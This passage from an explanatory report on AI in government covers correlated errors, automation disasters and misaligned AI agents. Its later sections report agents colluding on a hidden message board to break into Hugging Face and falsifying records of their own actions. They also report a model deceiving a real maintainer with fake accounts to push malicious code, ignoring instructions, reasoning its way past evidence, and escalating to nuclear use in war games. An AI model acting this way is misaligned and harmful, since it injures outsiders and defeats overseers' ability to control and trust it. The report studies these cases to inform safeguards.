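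Outsiders can't easily tell whether agencies follow advice like this. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, asks how someone could challenge an agency's improper use of AI in court. In her abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), she points out that the challenger would first need to know which rules AI helped to write. Agencies don't disclose this, and AI-written text can go unnoticed. The problem could get worse, because National Archives guidance lets staff use AI for "personal convenience" without keeping the usual records, according to Will's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (2026). An official who asks a chatbot to tidy a sentence hardly needs to file the exchange. But if she asks it for the best arguments for abolishing a rule, the wording of her question could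 show the agency's reasoning, and there may be no record of it.

Agencies have their own reason to keep good records, because an agency that cannot show how it reached its conclusions will find it harder to defend them. Former federal officials warn that courts could overturn actions in which AI played a part, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

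### Do language models take sides?

A language model that advises on policy may also have a political leaning, which it can pick up from its training text or from the people who rated its answers during training. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On most questions, people saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and many Democrats agreed. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people saw less slant.

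This study measured what readers perceived. An answer can seem slanted because the facts favour one party, so a perfectly accurate model could still score badly.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a different method in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). It gave models pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as requests for essays supporting each party's health policy, and checked whether they put the same effort into both. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 96%, two Claude models 95% and 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic designed the test and used one of its own models to grade the answers, though its models did not come first. Companies have since replaced many of these models, so an agency would have to test the ones it plans to use.

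Even-handedness also matters less for policy work than it might seem. A model can write equally good essays for both parties and still favour one side when an official asks it a single question, especially if the question hints at the answer she wants. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that models' answers to a popular political quiz changed when the researchers reworded the prompt slightly or stopped forcing the models to pick a listed option. A model's apparent position may therefore depend partly on the test.

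For an agency, this sensitivity could be a bigger problem than a steady lean. Models tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear, a habit known as *sycophancy*. If one official asks which housing rules impose unnecessary burdens and another asks which rules protect tenants from losing their homes, the same rule could appear on both lists. Ascher recommends asking a model for objections before it reaches a conclusion, repeating important questions in slightly different words, and showing reviewers the prompts as well as the answers. Reviewers need to see the prompts because repeating a question can expose an answer that depends on chance, but not a bias that every version of the prompt shares. At HUD, a reviewer would have learned more about the results from reading that deletion was the default than from checking the model's politics.

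Governments can't make models objective simply by requiring them to be neutral. A presidential order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told agencies to buy only models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It also singled out diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology. Supporters and opponents of the order would disagree about whether this removes a bias or adds one.

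### When people disagree about the aims

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who write about technology and democracy, accept in Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* that AI could in theory revise old laws in a nonpartisan way. It could remove duplicated provisions and modernise the language, as people have done in Ireland without AI. But they argue that the people behind DOGE's plan, and similar ones in Ohio, Virginia and Congress, openly want fewer limits on business, and that AI serves this aim when they use it. That is a reason not to present the results as neutral, though not by itself a reason to reject the plans, since voters may share the aim.

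An August 2026 court case shows which parts of a policy can be checked objectively. Congress had funded programmes to reduce teenage pregnancy, most of which were meant to copy approaches that rigorous studies had shown to work. The Department of Health and Human Services then required grant recipients to promote abstinence and "body literacy", a vaguely defined idea about understanding how the body works. In *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that the department was "perfectly entitled" to its own views on teenage pregnancy, and even on whether it is worth preventing. But the department still had to follow the purpose Congress had set, give reasons and deal with the evidence.

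The judge found that it had probably failed to do so, and temporarily blocked the new policy. The record suggested that teaching only abstinence does not generally reduce teenage pregnancy, and HHS acknowledged that there were almost no educational standards for body literacy. Its funding notices also cited studies that apparently did not exist or did not support its claims. According to evidence the court cited, five of seven articles could not be found as described, and two of those seemed entirely made up.

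The judge called such citations "a hallmark of AI-generated citations" but did not find that HHS had used AI. They would have been just as bad if a person had invented them. HealthDay (2026) notes that an earlier federal report on children's health also cited studies that did not exist. In both cases, a clerk could have found the problem in an afternoon by checking a library catalogue. That kind of check cannot settle whether the government should promote abstinence.

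AI might still help people who disagree about aims. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a model that read the opinions of people in small groups and drafted a statement the group might support. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. But a government that used such a tool would still have to make political choices about who takes part and whether a statement that most people like is good enough if a few strongly object.

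An agency can also show how much a recommendation depends on its values. The road safety rule that costs $100 million and prevents nine deaths is worthwhile if preventing a death is worth more than about $11.1 million. Software could calculate this break-even figure for every proposed rule. Many rules would pass or fail at any value that people seriously defend, so officials could decide those without agreeing on an exact number. For the rest, the agency could publish the figure and let elected politicians argue about whether preventing a death is worth that much.

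## How does a small error become a disaster when no person can stop it?

Two systems that make the same number of mistakes on average can have very different worst years. *Tail risk* is a small chance of a very large loss, which doesn't show up in an average. Automation can raise this risk because many decisions can share one fault, software can repeat the fault faster than anyone can react, and the result may be impossible to undo. A misread payslip or an unfinished update can be enough to cause such a loss, even if the software has no unwanted aim.

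### The arithmetic of a shared fault

Suppose an agency makes *N* decisions, each with a probability *p* of being wrong. If a wrong decision counts as 1 and a right one as 0, the variance of a single decision, which measures how far it tends to fall from the average, is *p*(1 − *p*).

The variance of the total number of errors has two parts. The first is the sum of the *N* individual variances. The second comes from decisions that go wrong together. Counting each pair in both orders, there are *N*(*N* − 1) pairs, and if any two decisions have a correlation of *r*, each pair adds *rp*(1 − *p*). Therefore

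*variance of total errors = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)rp(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]*

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and shows roughly how far a typical year's total is from the average. The table below is for an agency that makes a million decisions a year with a 1% error rate.

| Correlation (*r*) | Expected errors | Standard deviation | What could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
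| 0 (independent) | 10,000 | about 100 | Almost always between 9,700 and 10,300 errors |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | about 9,950 | In one standard model, a 1 in 20 chance of more than 30,000 errors |
| 1 (one shared fault) | 10,000 | about 99,500 | A 99% chance of no errors and a 1% chance of a million |

When 1% of decisions are wrong, a correlation of just 0.01 between errors means that if one claimant's decision is wrong, the chance that another's is wrong rises to about 2%. An auditor looking at a few files would never notice. But a million decisions form about half a trillion pairs, and together these small correlations make the standard deviation of the number of wrong decisions 100 times as large as it would be if errors were independent.

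A good record is weak evidence that a system has no such fault. If a fault has a 1% chance each year of making every decision wrong, the agency still has about a 90% chance of going ten years without this happening.

As errors spread, each one can do more harm. An appeals office with enough staff for 15,000 cases can deal with 10,000 wrong refusals, but 200,000 would overwhelm it, and families would lose their homes while they waited. An agency can correct a shared fault for everyone at once, but Australia took more than four years to do so with Robodebt.

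AI agents add another way for one fault to affect several decisions. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) warn in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* that errors can spread and grow when one agent's output becomes another's input. For example, if a housing agent records redundancy pay as a monthly salary, the agents handling council tax and school meals might rely on that figure, though neither made a mistake of its own.

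### When many institutions use the same model

A shared fault can also affect several institutions at once. If each of five banks has an independent 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good borrower, all five will reject her about 0.03% of the time. If they all use the same model and the same facts, the chance that all five reject her is 20%. Researchers call this reliance on one model *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with planting a single crop.

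*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) provides the first large-scale evidence from hiring algorithms in use. It examines models from pymetrics, a company that sells hiring assessments. Forty-two of the models screened applicants for more than one employer. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten. An applicant would have to apply for 25 positions to get the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

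The researchers also reanalysed the 83,000 fictitious applications from the discrimination study in the previous section. Human employers' rejections, by contrast, closely matched the pattern that independent decisions would produce. This comparison may somewhat overstate employers' independence, because the invented applicants were fairly similar and gave employers little to agree about. The 4% figure also doesn't show that those applicants deserved a job.

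Buying models from different suppliers may not prevent them from making the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The models date from 2024 and earlier, but this pattern gives little reason to expect better models to fail in more varied ways.

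Kim and colleagues also found that a model used to grade others overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked their answers as correct when they made the same mistakes it did. This is a problem for any agency that plans to have one AI system check another, as the UAE does.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that how much agreement between models is too much depends partly on how the researcher defines independence and which models and questions are included. Two models may choose the same wrong answer because it is the most tempting one, and people might choose it too. A researcher who allows for that will find less monoculture than one who assumes random guessing.

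Hedden and Raghavan (2026) give the most thorough defence of shared models in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. They point out that if there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job whether employers use one algorithm or 90. A candidate the first employer ranks second may well get the next job, since the top candidate is no longer available. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, successful applicants got jobs they liked better when all employers used the same model, because the same people received several offers and could choose.

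This is a good answer for hiring, where the number of jobs limits how many people can succeed, but it doesn't apply to benefits. A housing office pays everyone who meets the rules, so wrongly refusing one claimant doesn't create a place for another. Hedden and Raghavan accept that using different algorithms helps more people succeed when everyone above a fixed score gets an offer, though they consider such a rule unrealistic for jobs. They also expect competition to limit the damage, because an employer can profit by finding good candidates its rivals overlook. Claimants lack that protection because they can't take their cases to a rival housing office.

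They also propose combining several algorithms into one. In their simulations of hiring, a shared score that averaged many independent estimates did slightly better than letting each employer use its own estimate, and both did better than a single ordinary algorithm. Averaging removes errors that differ between the estimates but not errors they all share, and a faulty update to the combined system would still affect everybody.

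Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, showed that developers with only one set of data can sometimes train several models that will not all fail the same person. Training usually involves random choices, such as where to start. If a person's result depends mainly on those choices, retraining with new ones makes it much less likely that every model will be wrong about them. Their proof covers training methods that meet a particular stability condition.

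Buying five models trained on the same records may give the agency very little protection when the problem is in the data. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a small group with an unusual but good work history. A random set of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of including nobody from this group, and every model trained on it could then make the same mistake about the group's members. With 5,000 records, the chance falls to 0.7%. The agency needs more data, or data about the people it has missed.

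### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The faster an automated system acts, the more harm a fault can do before someone stops it. On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault that ran for about 45 minutes. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

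Knight used software to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In 2003 it stopped using a feature called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg had a counter that stopped it once an order was complete. Knight moved that counter in 2005 and never retested the old code.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

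When trading began, the missed server ran Power Peg, which no longer stopped when it should have. In 45 minutes, Knight's software turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. A clerk making the same mistake by phone, at one trade a minute, would have made 45 trades in that time.

Senior staff at Knight saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit. But the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders, and the monitoring screen did not display the limit. At the morning's average rate, Knight would have passed $2 million in about a second.

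The technology team then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused them to run Power Peg too. By the time Knight stopped sending orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It later paid $12 million to settle the charges, according to the SEC (2013).

Knight had people on the loop with the authority to intervene and a strong financial reason to do so. But they had no clear instructions on when to disconnect the system, and they were trying to diagnose the fault while the system was still trading. The SEC concluded that having a second person check the installation could have prevented the loss. A limit that automatically stopped the orders would have kept the loss small.

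### The crash of 6 May 2010

Knight's loss began with a broken program, but the main programs involved in the American market crash two years earlier had followed their owners' instructions. That crash and most of the recovery took about half an hour.

Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, published their findings that September, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects them. Investors were already nervous about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. a fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling prices. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed.

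High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. In 14 seconds these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200, so they added very little lasting demand.

Schapiro (2010), then the SEC's chair, told Congress that the Dow Jones index of large American companies was down 3.9% on the day at 2:42. It lost another 573 points in the next five minutes, bringing the fall to 9.16%, which was still too small to trigger the market-wide halt then in force.

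A smaller automatic mechanism had already stopped the fall in the futures market. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. But many individual shares kept falling for several minutes because firms had stopped offering to buy them, and some sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those of moments before.

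People still disagree about how much each participant was to blame. CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, described the large sale as genuine hedging and said its safeguards had worked as designed. *The Flash Crash*, a research presentation on the futures trading, concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and behaved much as they had on the previous three days. Both points could be right. A trader who never holds much stock may do no harm on a normal day but won't absorb a large sale when everyone else has stopped buying.

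No supervisor could have assessed the situation during the five-second pause. The software's pause gave investors time, and those who thought prices were too low then decided to buy. This is good evidence for automatic limits, or circuit breakers, but rather weak evidence for having someone watch a screen.

Few government decisions happen this fast, but a slower system can do as much damage if nobody notices the fault. Michigan's fraud system produced its tens of thousands of findings over almost two years. A warning after a week would have prevented most of them, whereas at Knight a warning after even ten minutes would have been too late.

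### The false missile alarm of 1983

The exchanges could cancel the strangest trades of 2010, but some of an agency's actions can't be undone. In those cases even a low error rate can be a serious risk, because years of good decisions don't make up for one disaster. If a system has a 1% chance each year of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one in 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

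Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from Soviet satellites. The satellites had entered service that year and were meant to give leaders about 30 minutes' notice of an American nuclear attack, twice as much as ground radar gave. They reported one missile launch and then four more.

There were no missiles. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the satellite, the sun and an American missile base had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight straight into the sensors. The Soviet designers had chosen the viewing angle to reduce interference from sunlight, but in these rare conditions it increased it.

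Petrov judged the alarm false, reasoning that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that he distrusted the new satellites and that ground radar showed nothing unusual. Forden and colleagues write that he took no action, but Chatham House says he reported a false alarm to his superiors, which fits better with his duty to assess the warning. Investigators later examined his conduct, and he believed they wanted a scapegoat for equipment the military had rushed into service.

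Popular accounts often credit Petrov with single-handedly preventing a nuclear war, which probably overstates how close the Soviet Union came to launching. One account, published by the National Security Archive, describes his job as alerting his superiors for an immediate counter-strike. But several higher command centres would also have assessed the alarm, and Soviet plans at the time were to retaliate only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. A confirmed alarm would most likely have led to a preliminary command, which, as Chatham House explains, would have prepared the chain of command to receive a launch order.

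Even that would have been dangerous, because relations with the United States were very tense, and Soviet forces on higher alert could have alarmed the Americans or made a second mistake more likely. Petrov deserves credit for a good decision under pressure, but the design of the system also helped, because no single sensor could start a launch. If the Soviet Union had connected the satellites directly to its missiles, his doubts would have made no difference.

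### People also fail together

Human errors can be correlated. Hedden and Raghavan cite evidence that hiring managers overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with foreign accents, so an applicant can meet the same prejudice at every company. Rules can have the same effect, as when Michigan's investigators accepted the same misleading wage averages as the computer. In 2010 many firms stopped buying at once because the same fall in prices frightened them all. Obedience can also prolong a shared error, and may have done so when Robodebt continued for years despite lawyers' warnings.

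The variance formula shows that dividing decisions among many people makes the total number of errors vary less when their mistakes are independent. Imagine that 1,000 officials make 1,000 decisions each, and that each official has a 1% chance of misunderstanding a rule and getting every case wrong. The expected number of errors is again 10,000. If the misunderstandings are independent, the standard deviation is about 3,150, compared with 99,500 for a single program with the same 1% chance of getting every case wrong. If the officials all learn the rule from one memo, so that either all of them misunderstand it or none do, the standard deviation is also 99,500.

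A person can also stop a shared error by using information the system lacks, as the child protection workers did when risk scores were faulty. Similarly, Petrov knew what an attack would probably look like and could check the radar.

People may also be better than language models at deliberately choosing differently from others. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues (2026) in which language models kept making similar choices even when they would have earned more by diverging, while human participants did diverge. This ability is useful in a market, where avoiding the popular choice can be profitable. An official applying benefit law gets no such reward, and claimants would not want her to depart from the rules just to be different.

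Differences between human judges can also be unfair. Replacing Miami's inconsistent asylum judges with one model would treat applicants more evenly, but it would increase the risk of wronging all of them at once.

Machines can also provide useful variety if they fail for different reasons. A second satellite beside the one that raised Petrov's alarm would have seen the same sunlit clouds. The year after the alarm, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different kind of orbit as a backup, so that at least one satellite would always have a view of the American missile fields without reflections.

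## What might an AI system with real authority do that nobody intended?

Knight Capital's software did harm, and the Soviet satellites nearly did, because they gave results their designers never wanted. An AI agent can also do harm by competently pursuing an aim that its developers and users did not want, which is called *misaligned action*. "Aim" here means only the result that the system's behaviour works towards, so the system need not be conscious or want anything.

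Suppose a housing office uses an agent to clear its backlog, and the developers trained it to close as many claims as possible. The agent might find that many claimants give up after a third request for documents, and start sending everyone a third request. Every letter would be accurate and the backlog would shrink, but some eligible families would give up, which nobody at the office wanted. This differs from an error such as counting redundancy pay as ordinary wages, because the agent would be closing claims as it was trained to do.

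An AI agent can pursue an aim nobody intended without making a calculation error, so an auditor who checked its sums would find nothing wrong. Better software usually makes fewer errors, but a more capable agent may be better at achieving an unwanted aim. It may also find a way around a check that blocks it, whereas an ordinary error, such as misreading a payslip, does not adapt to checks.

### The argument in steps

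The case for worrying about misaligned action goes like this:

1. Training shapes a system's aims imperfectly. Developers reward results they can measure, such as closed claims, and the system may learn to pursue the measure instead of what they had in mind.
2. Authority gives the system the means to pursue those aims, such as accounts, money or legal powers.
3. If nobody approves its steps, nothing interrupts the plan before it takes effect.
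4. A system with authority can therefore do serious harm that nobody intended.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) illustrates the third step with a security system that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard who has to decide what happens next can look at the video and see that there is no weapon. If the same system controls an autonomous weapon, there may be no one who can stop the attack. This example involves an error, but a guard could interrupt a misaligned action in the same way.

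The argument shows that such harm is possible, but not how likely it is. In July 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations and people during two separate tests. These attacks provide some evidence about each step of the argument.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that tests how well AI can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes what they did instead. METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days.

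Some AI agents were given tasks that the designers had unintentionally made impossible. These agents looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents shared an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

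About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into its servers. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had got those answers, and they hoped to find clues about the scorer there. OpenAI had never put that check in place.

METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought the research into cheating would be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of 533 agents that had been on the board for some time when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The cases METR found were small tests, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the scorer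 rather than people.

METR took no payment for the investigation, but it worked under limits. OpenAI set the dates and could remove confidential information, and the investigators relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts. The seven questions METR and OpenAI agreed on did not cover how training had produced this behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse.

### The British test

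Later in July, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of several models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that nobody had told the models to avoid the internet.

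Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes AISI as saying it had never seen unprompted "deception of this severity" against a real person. In this case, having a human in the loop was enough to stop the code, because the maintainer refused it. AISI has found no real-world harm.

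Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation for the institute to find out whether this was an honest mistake (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). They inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the model's summary of its own work. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real. With all 16 in place, the model continued the attack in all 25 replays. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it mostly said that an attack would harm a real person. After they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

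The model often gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was not real. It treated the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign of a planted character, although many real programmers use them. Every clearly invalid reason that the researchers identified supported carrying on with the task. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, though they had no access to the training.

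The institute said its own design choices had "to some degree" enabled the incident, according to a statement quoted by The Record. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

Anthropic had also changed its mind about three similar incidents in its own tests, in which a misconfiguration left models connected to the internet. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models said they thought their targets were simulated. In a fuller assessment in September, it concluded that the models had tended to misread or ignore evidence that the targets were real, and had acted recklessly. It found no sign that they had pursued any goal beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight. It also disclosed a fourth incident, which it had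 not yet studied in the same depth.

### Would these systems do this in ordinary use?

The tests may have provoked the behaviour they found. The developers had told the agents to hack something, some tasks had no permitted solution, and in the British test the safeguards were off. The institute said these conditions do not reflect commercial use, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from tests and training and found no other incident as severe as the four it had identified. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, but in most of those transcripts the model probably had no way to reach a real target.

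At least one agent has behaved badly outside a test. Anthropic describes how a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent, which nobody had asked to hack anything, then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse his decision. One case can't show how common this is.

Tests can also fail to provoke behaviour that appears later. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic rated its behaviour as roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. After the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges, several times each in most cases, and counted how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

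| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Opus 4.8 often ran out of space before finishing a challenge, so its true rate may be higher. Even so, the gap between it and Mythos 5 is large for two models that looked similar before release.

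The table partly supports the sceptics' claim that newer models behave better. Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5, but OpenAI's got worse from one model to the next. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs the model stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated, and it might act differently if it thought they were real.

The improvement in Anthropic's models is also uncertain. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test. The newer Anthropic models did so much more often, so they may have behaved well because they suspected a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Anthropic has some evidence that training helped, since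 adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. The institute does not think its results can settle the question.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) had already warned in February that models were increasingly able to tell tests from real use, which makes a low score weaker evidence than it used to be. Even without this problem, a score of zero would leave some doubt. Opus 5.5 attempted no attacks in 300 runs, but a model that attacked in 1% of runs would also get through 300 without an attack about one time in 20.

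The first step of the argument therefore holds in a modest form. Some of the most advanced models have pursued assigned tasks in ways nobody wanted, even when they could say those ways were wrong. The evidence that training caused this is weaker. Anthropic found no single root cause, and biased reasoning did not become more common during the training runs it examined. The incidents also do not show a system seeking power for its own sake. In one of Anthropic's earlier incidents, Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency, but only to pay for a phone number it needed for its task.

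### Do narrow permissions solve the problem?

In the second step, authority supplies the means, so an obvious answer is to grant very little of it. A housing agent that can read tax records but not change them can't falsify them, whatever its goals.

The July incidents support this answer only if something outside the agent enforces the limits. In both cases, the permissions existed mainly in people's plans. OpenAI wanted its agents isolated from one another, but they all used a tool not designed to keep users apart. Anthropic incorrectly told its models in their prompts that they had no internet access.

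Practical barriers stopped some attacks in the British simulations. When Mythos 5 gave up, it usually cited an obstacle, such as being unable to create an account, rather than saying the attack would be wrong. The researchers worry that such a model would attack more often where attacking was easier. More capable models may also get past the barriers that stopped Mythos 5.

Clear instructions sometimes help too. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target in its exercise. When Anthropic replayed the incident with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But Mythos 5 sometimes ignored even a direct instruction, so an agency should use instructions only to supplement technical limits.

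Narrow permissions also do little about harm that an agent causes within its job. The housing agent that sends a third request for documents already has the access it needs, because sending letters is part of its job. The office could limit it to two requests, but only if someone had thought of the problem. Permissions are worth having because they limit the damage, but an agent that handles thousands of families can still do a lot of harm within them.

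The third step, that nothing interrupts the plan, is too strong. The software maintainer interrupted one plan by refusing the code, and Hugging Face ended another by cutting off the agents' access. Automatic safeguards can also interrupt plans. Anthropic calculates that the safeguards on its generally available model, Fable 5, would have blocked its three main incidents. A different monitor, which read the models' reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to conclude that no real harm was taking place.

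### What the incidents mean for a benefits office

An office that delegates benefit decisions has no reason to ask an agent to hack anything or to switch off its safeguards, so the July incidents are poor evidence of how often an agent would misbehave there. A more relevant trial would have agents decide realistic claims, with no hint that they were being tested, and look for results the office did not want.

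But an office could easily give agents a task they cannot complete honestly, which is the condition that set off the Hugging Face attack. Suppose it tells an agent to decide every claim within ten days, when the tax authority takes three weeks to answer queries. The agent can report that the target is impossible, or meet it by guessing people's incomes or recording slow claims as withdrawn. The UAE's plan to at least halve the time government operations take could create the same pressure wherever the work can't honestly be done that fast.

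Before launch, the office could give the agent some claims that it cannot lawfully settle and see whether it says so. Anthropic has added a similar exercise to its own tests, a hacking challenge with no permitted solution. The office should run this check itself, since the supplier's tests may not cover its work. It should repeat the check whenever the supplier replaces the model, because the institute's results varied so much between models.

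Rare misbehaviour can still affect many people in a large system. If an agent took a harmful shortcut in one task in a million, a government handling 308 million transactions a year, as the UAE does, would have about 308 cases a year. Those cases might also come close together, as happened when most of the agents on the message board joined the Hugging Face attack within a short time.

More encouragingly, an ordinary approval step stopped the attack on the software project. The maintainer knew the project, could read the proposed code and could refuse it without asking anyone. An official who has to approve an agent's plan in a few minutes, with only the agent's explanation to go on, would be easier to mislead. Mythos 5's explanations were wrong about the things a reviewer would have needed to know.

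### Language models in simulated wars

The stakes would be highest if an AI system had authority over military force. Researchers have had language models play governments in simulated crises to study how the models might use such authority.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had models run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions that ranged from peaceful negotiation to nuclear attack. Some games began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no crisis. All five models tested, which are now long out of date, escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The worst results came from a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and behave safely.

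In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in about 95% of the games, but large-scale strategic attacks were rare. No model gave in or withdrew, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

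The rise from "rare cases" to 95% does not show that models have become more warlike. Payne's games started with two nuclear powers already in a serious confrontation, whereas some earlier games started in peace. The effect of a deadline on GPT-5.2 also suggests that the rules of a game can matter as much as the model playing it.

A broader objection is that role-play may not predict how a model would act in reality. A model playing a president has nothing to lose and may produce what a president in a thriller would do. People also take risks in games that they would avoid in life, so the models need to be compared with human players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) made this comparison with 214 national security experts, using a fictional US-China crisis. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the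 scenario.

This is a good reason not to treat 95% as a forecast, but it is less reassuring than it sounds because it assumes that a model can distinguish a game from a real situation. Mythos 5 attacked a real person while stating that he was part of an exercise, and evidence to the contrary rarely stopped it. A military system that made the same mistake could act in a real crisis as it had in a simulated one.

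The simulations may also be more relevant to AI advice than to AI command, since a government is much more likely to ask a model for options than to let it give orders. If the model never recommends backing down, a leader who relies on it could miss the safest choice even though she makes every decision herself.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

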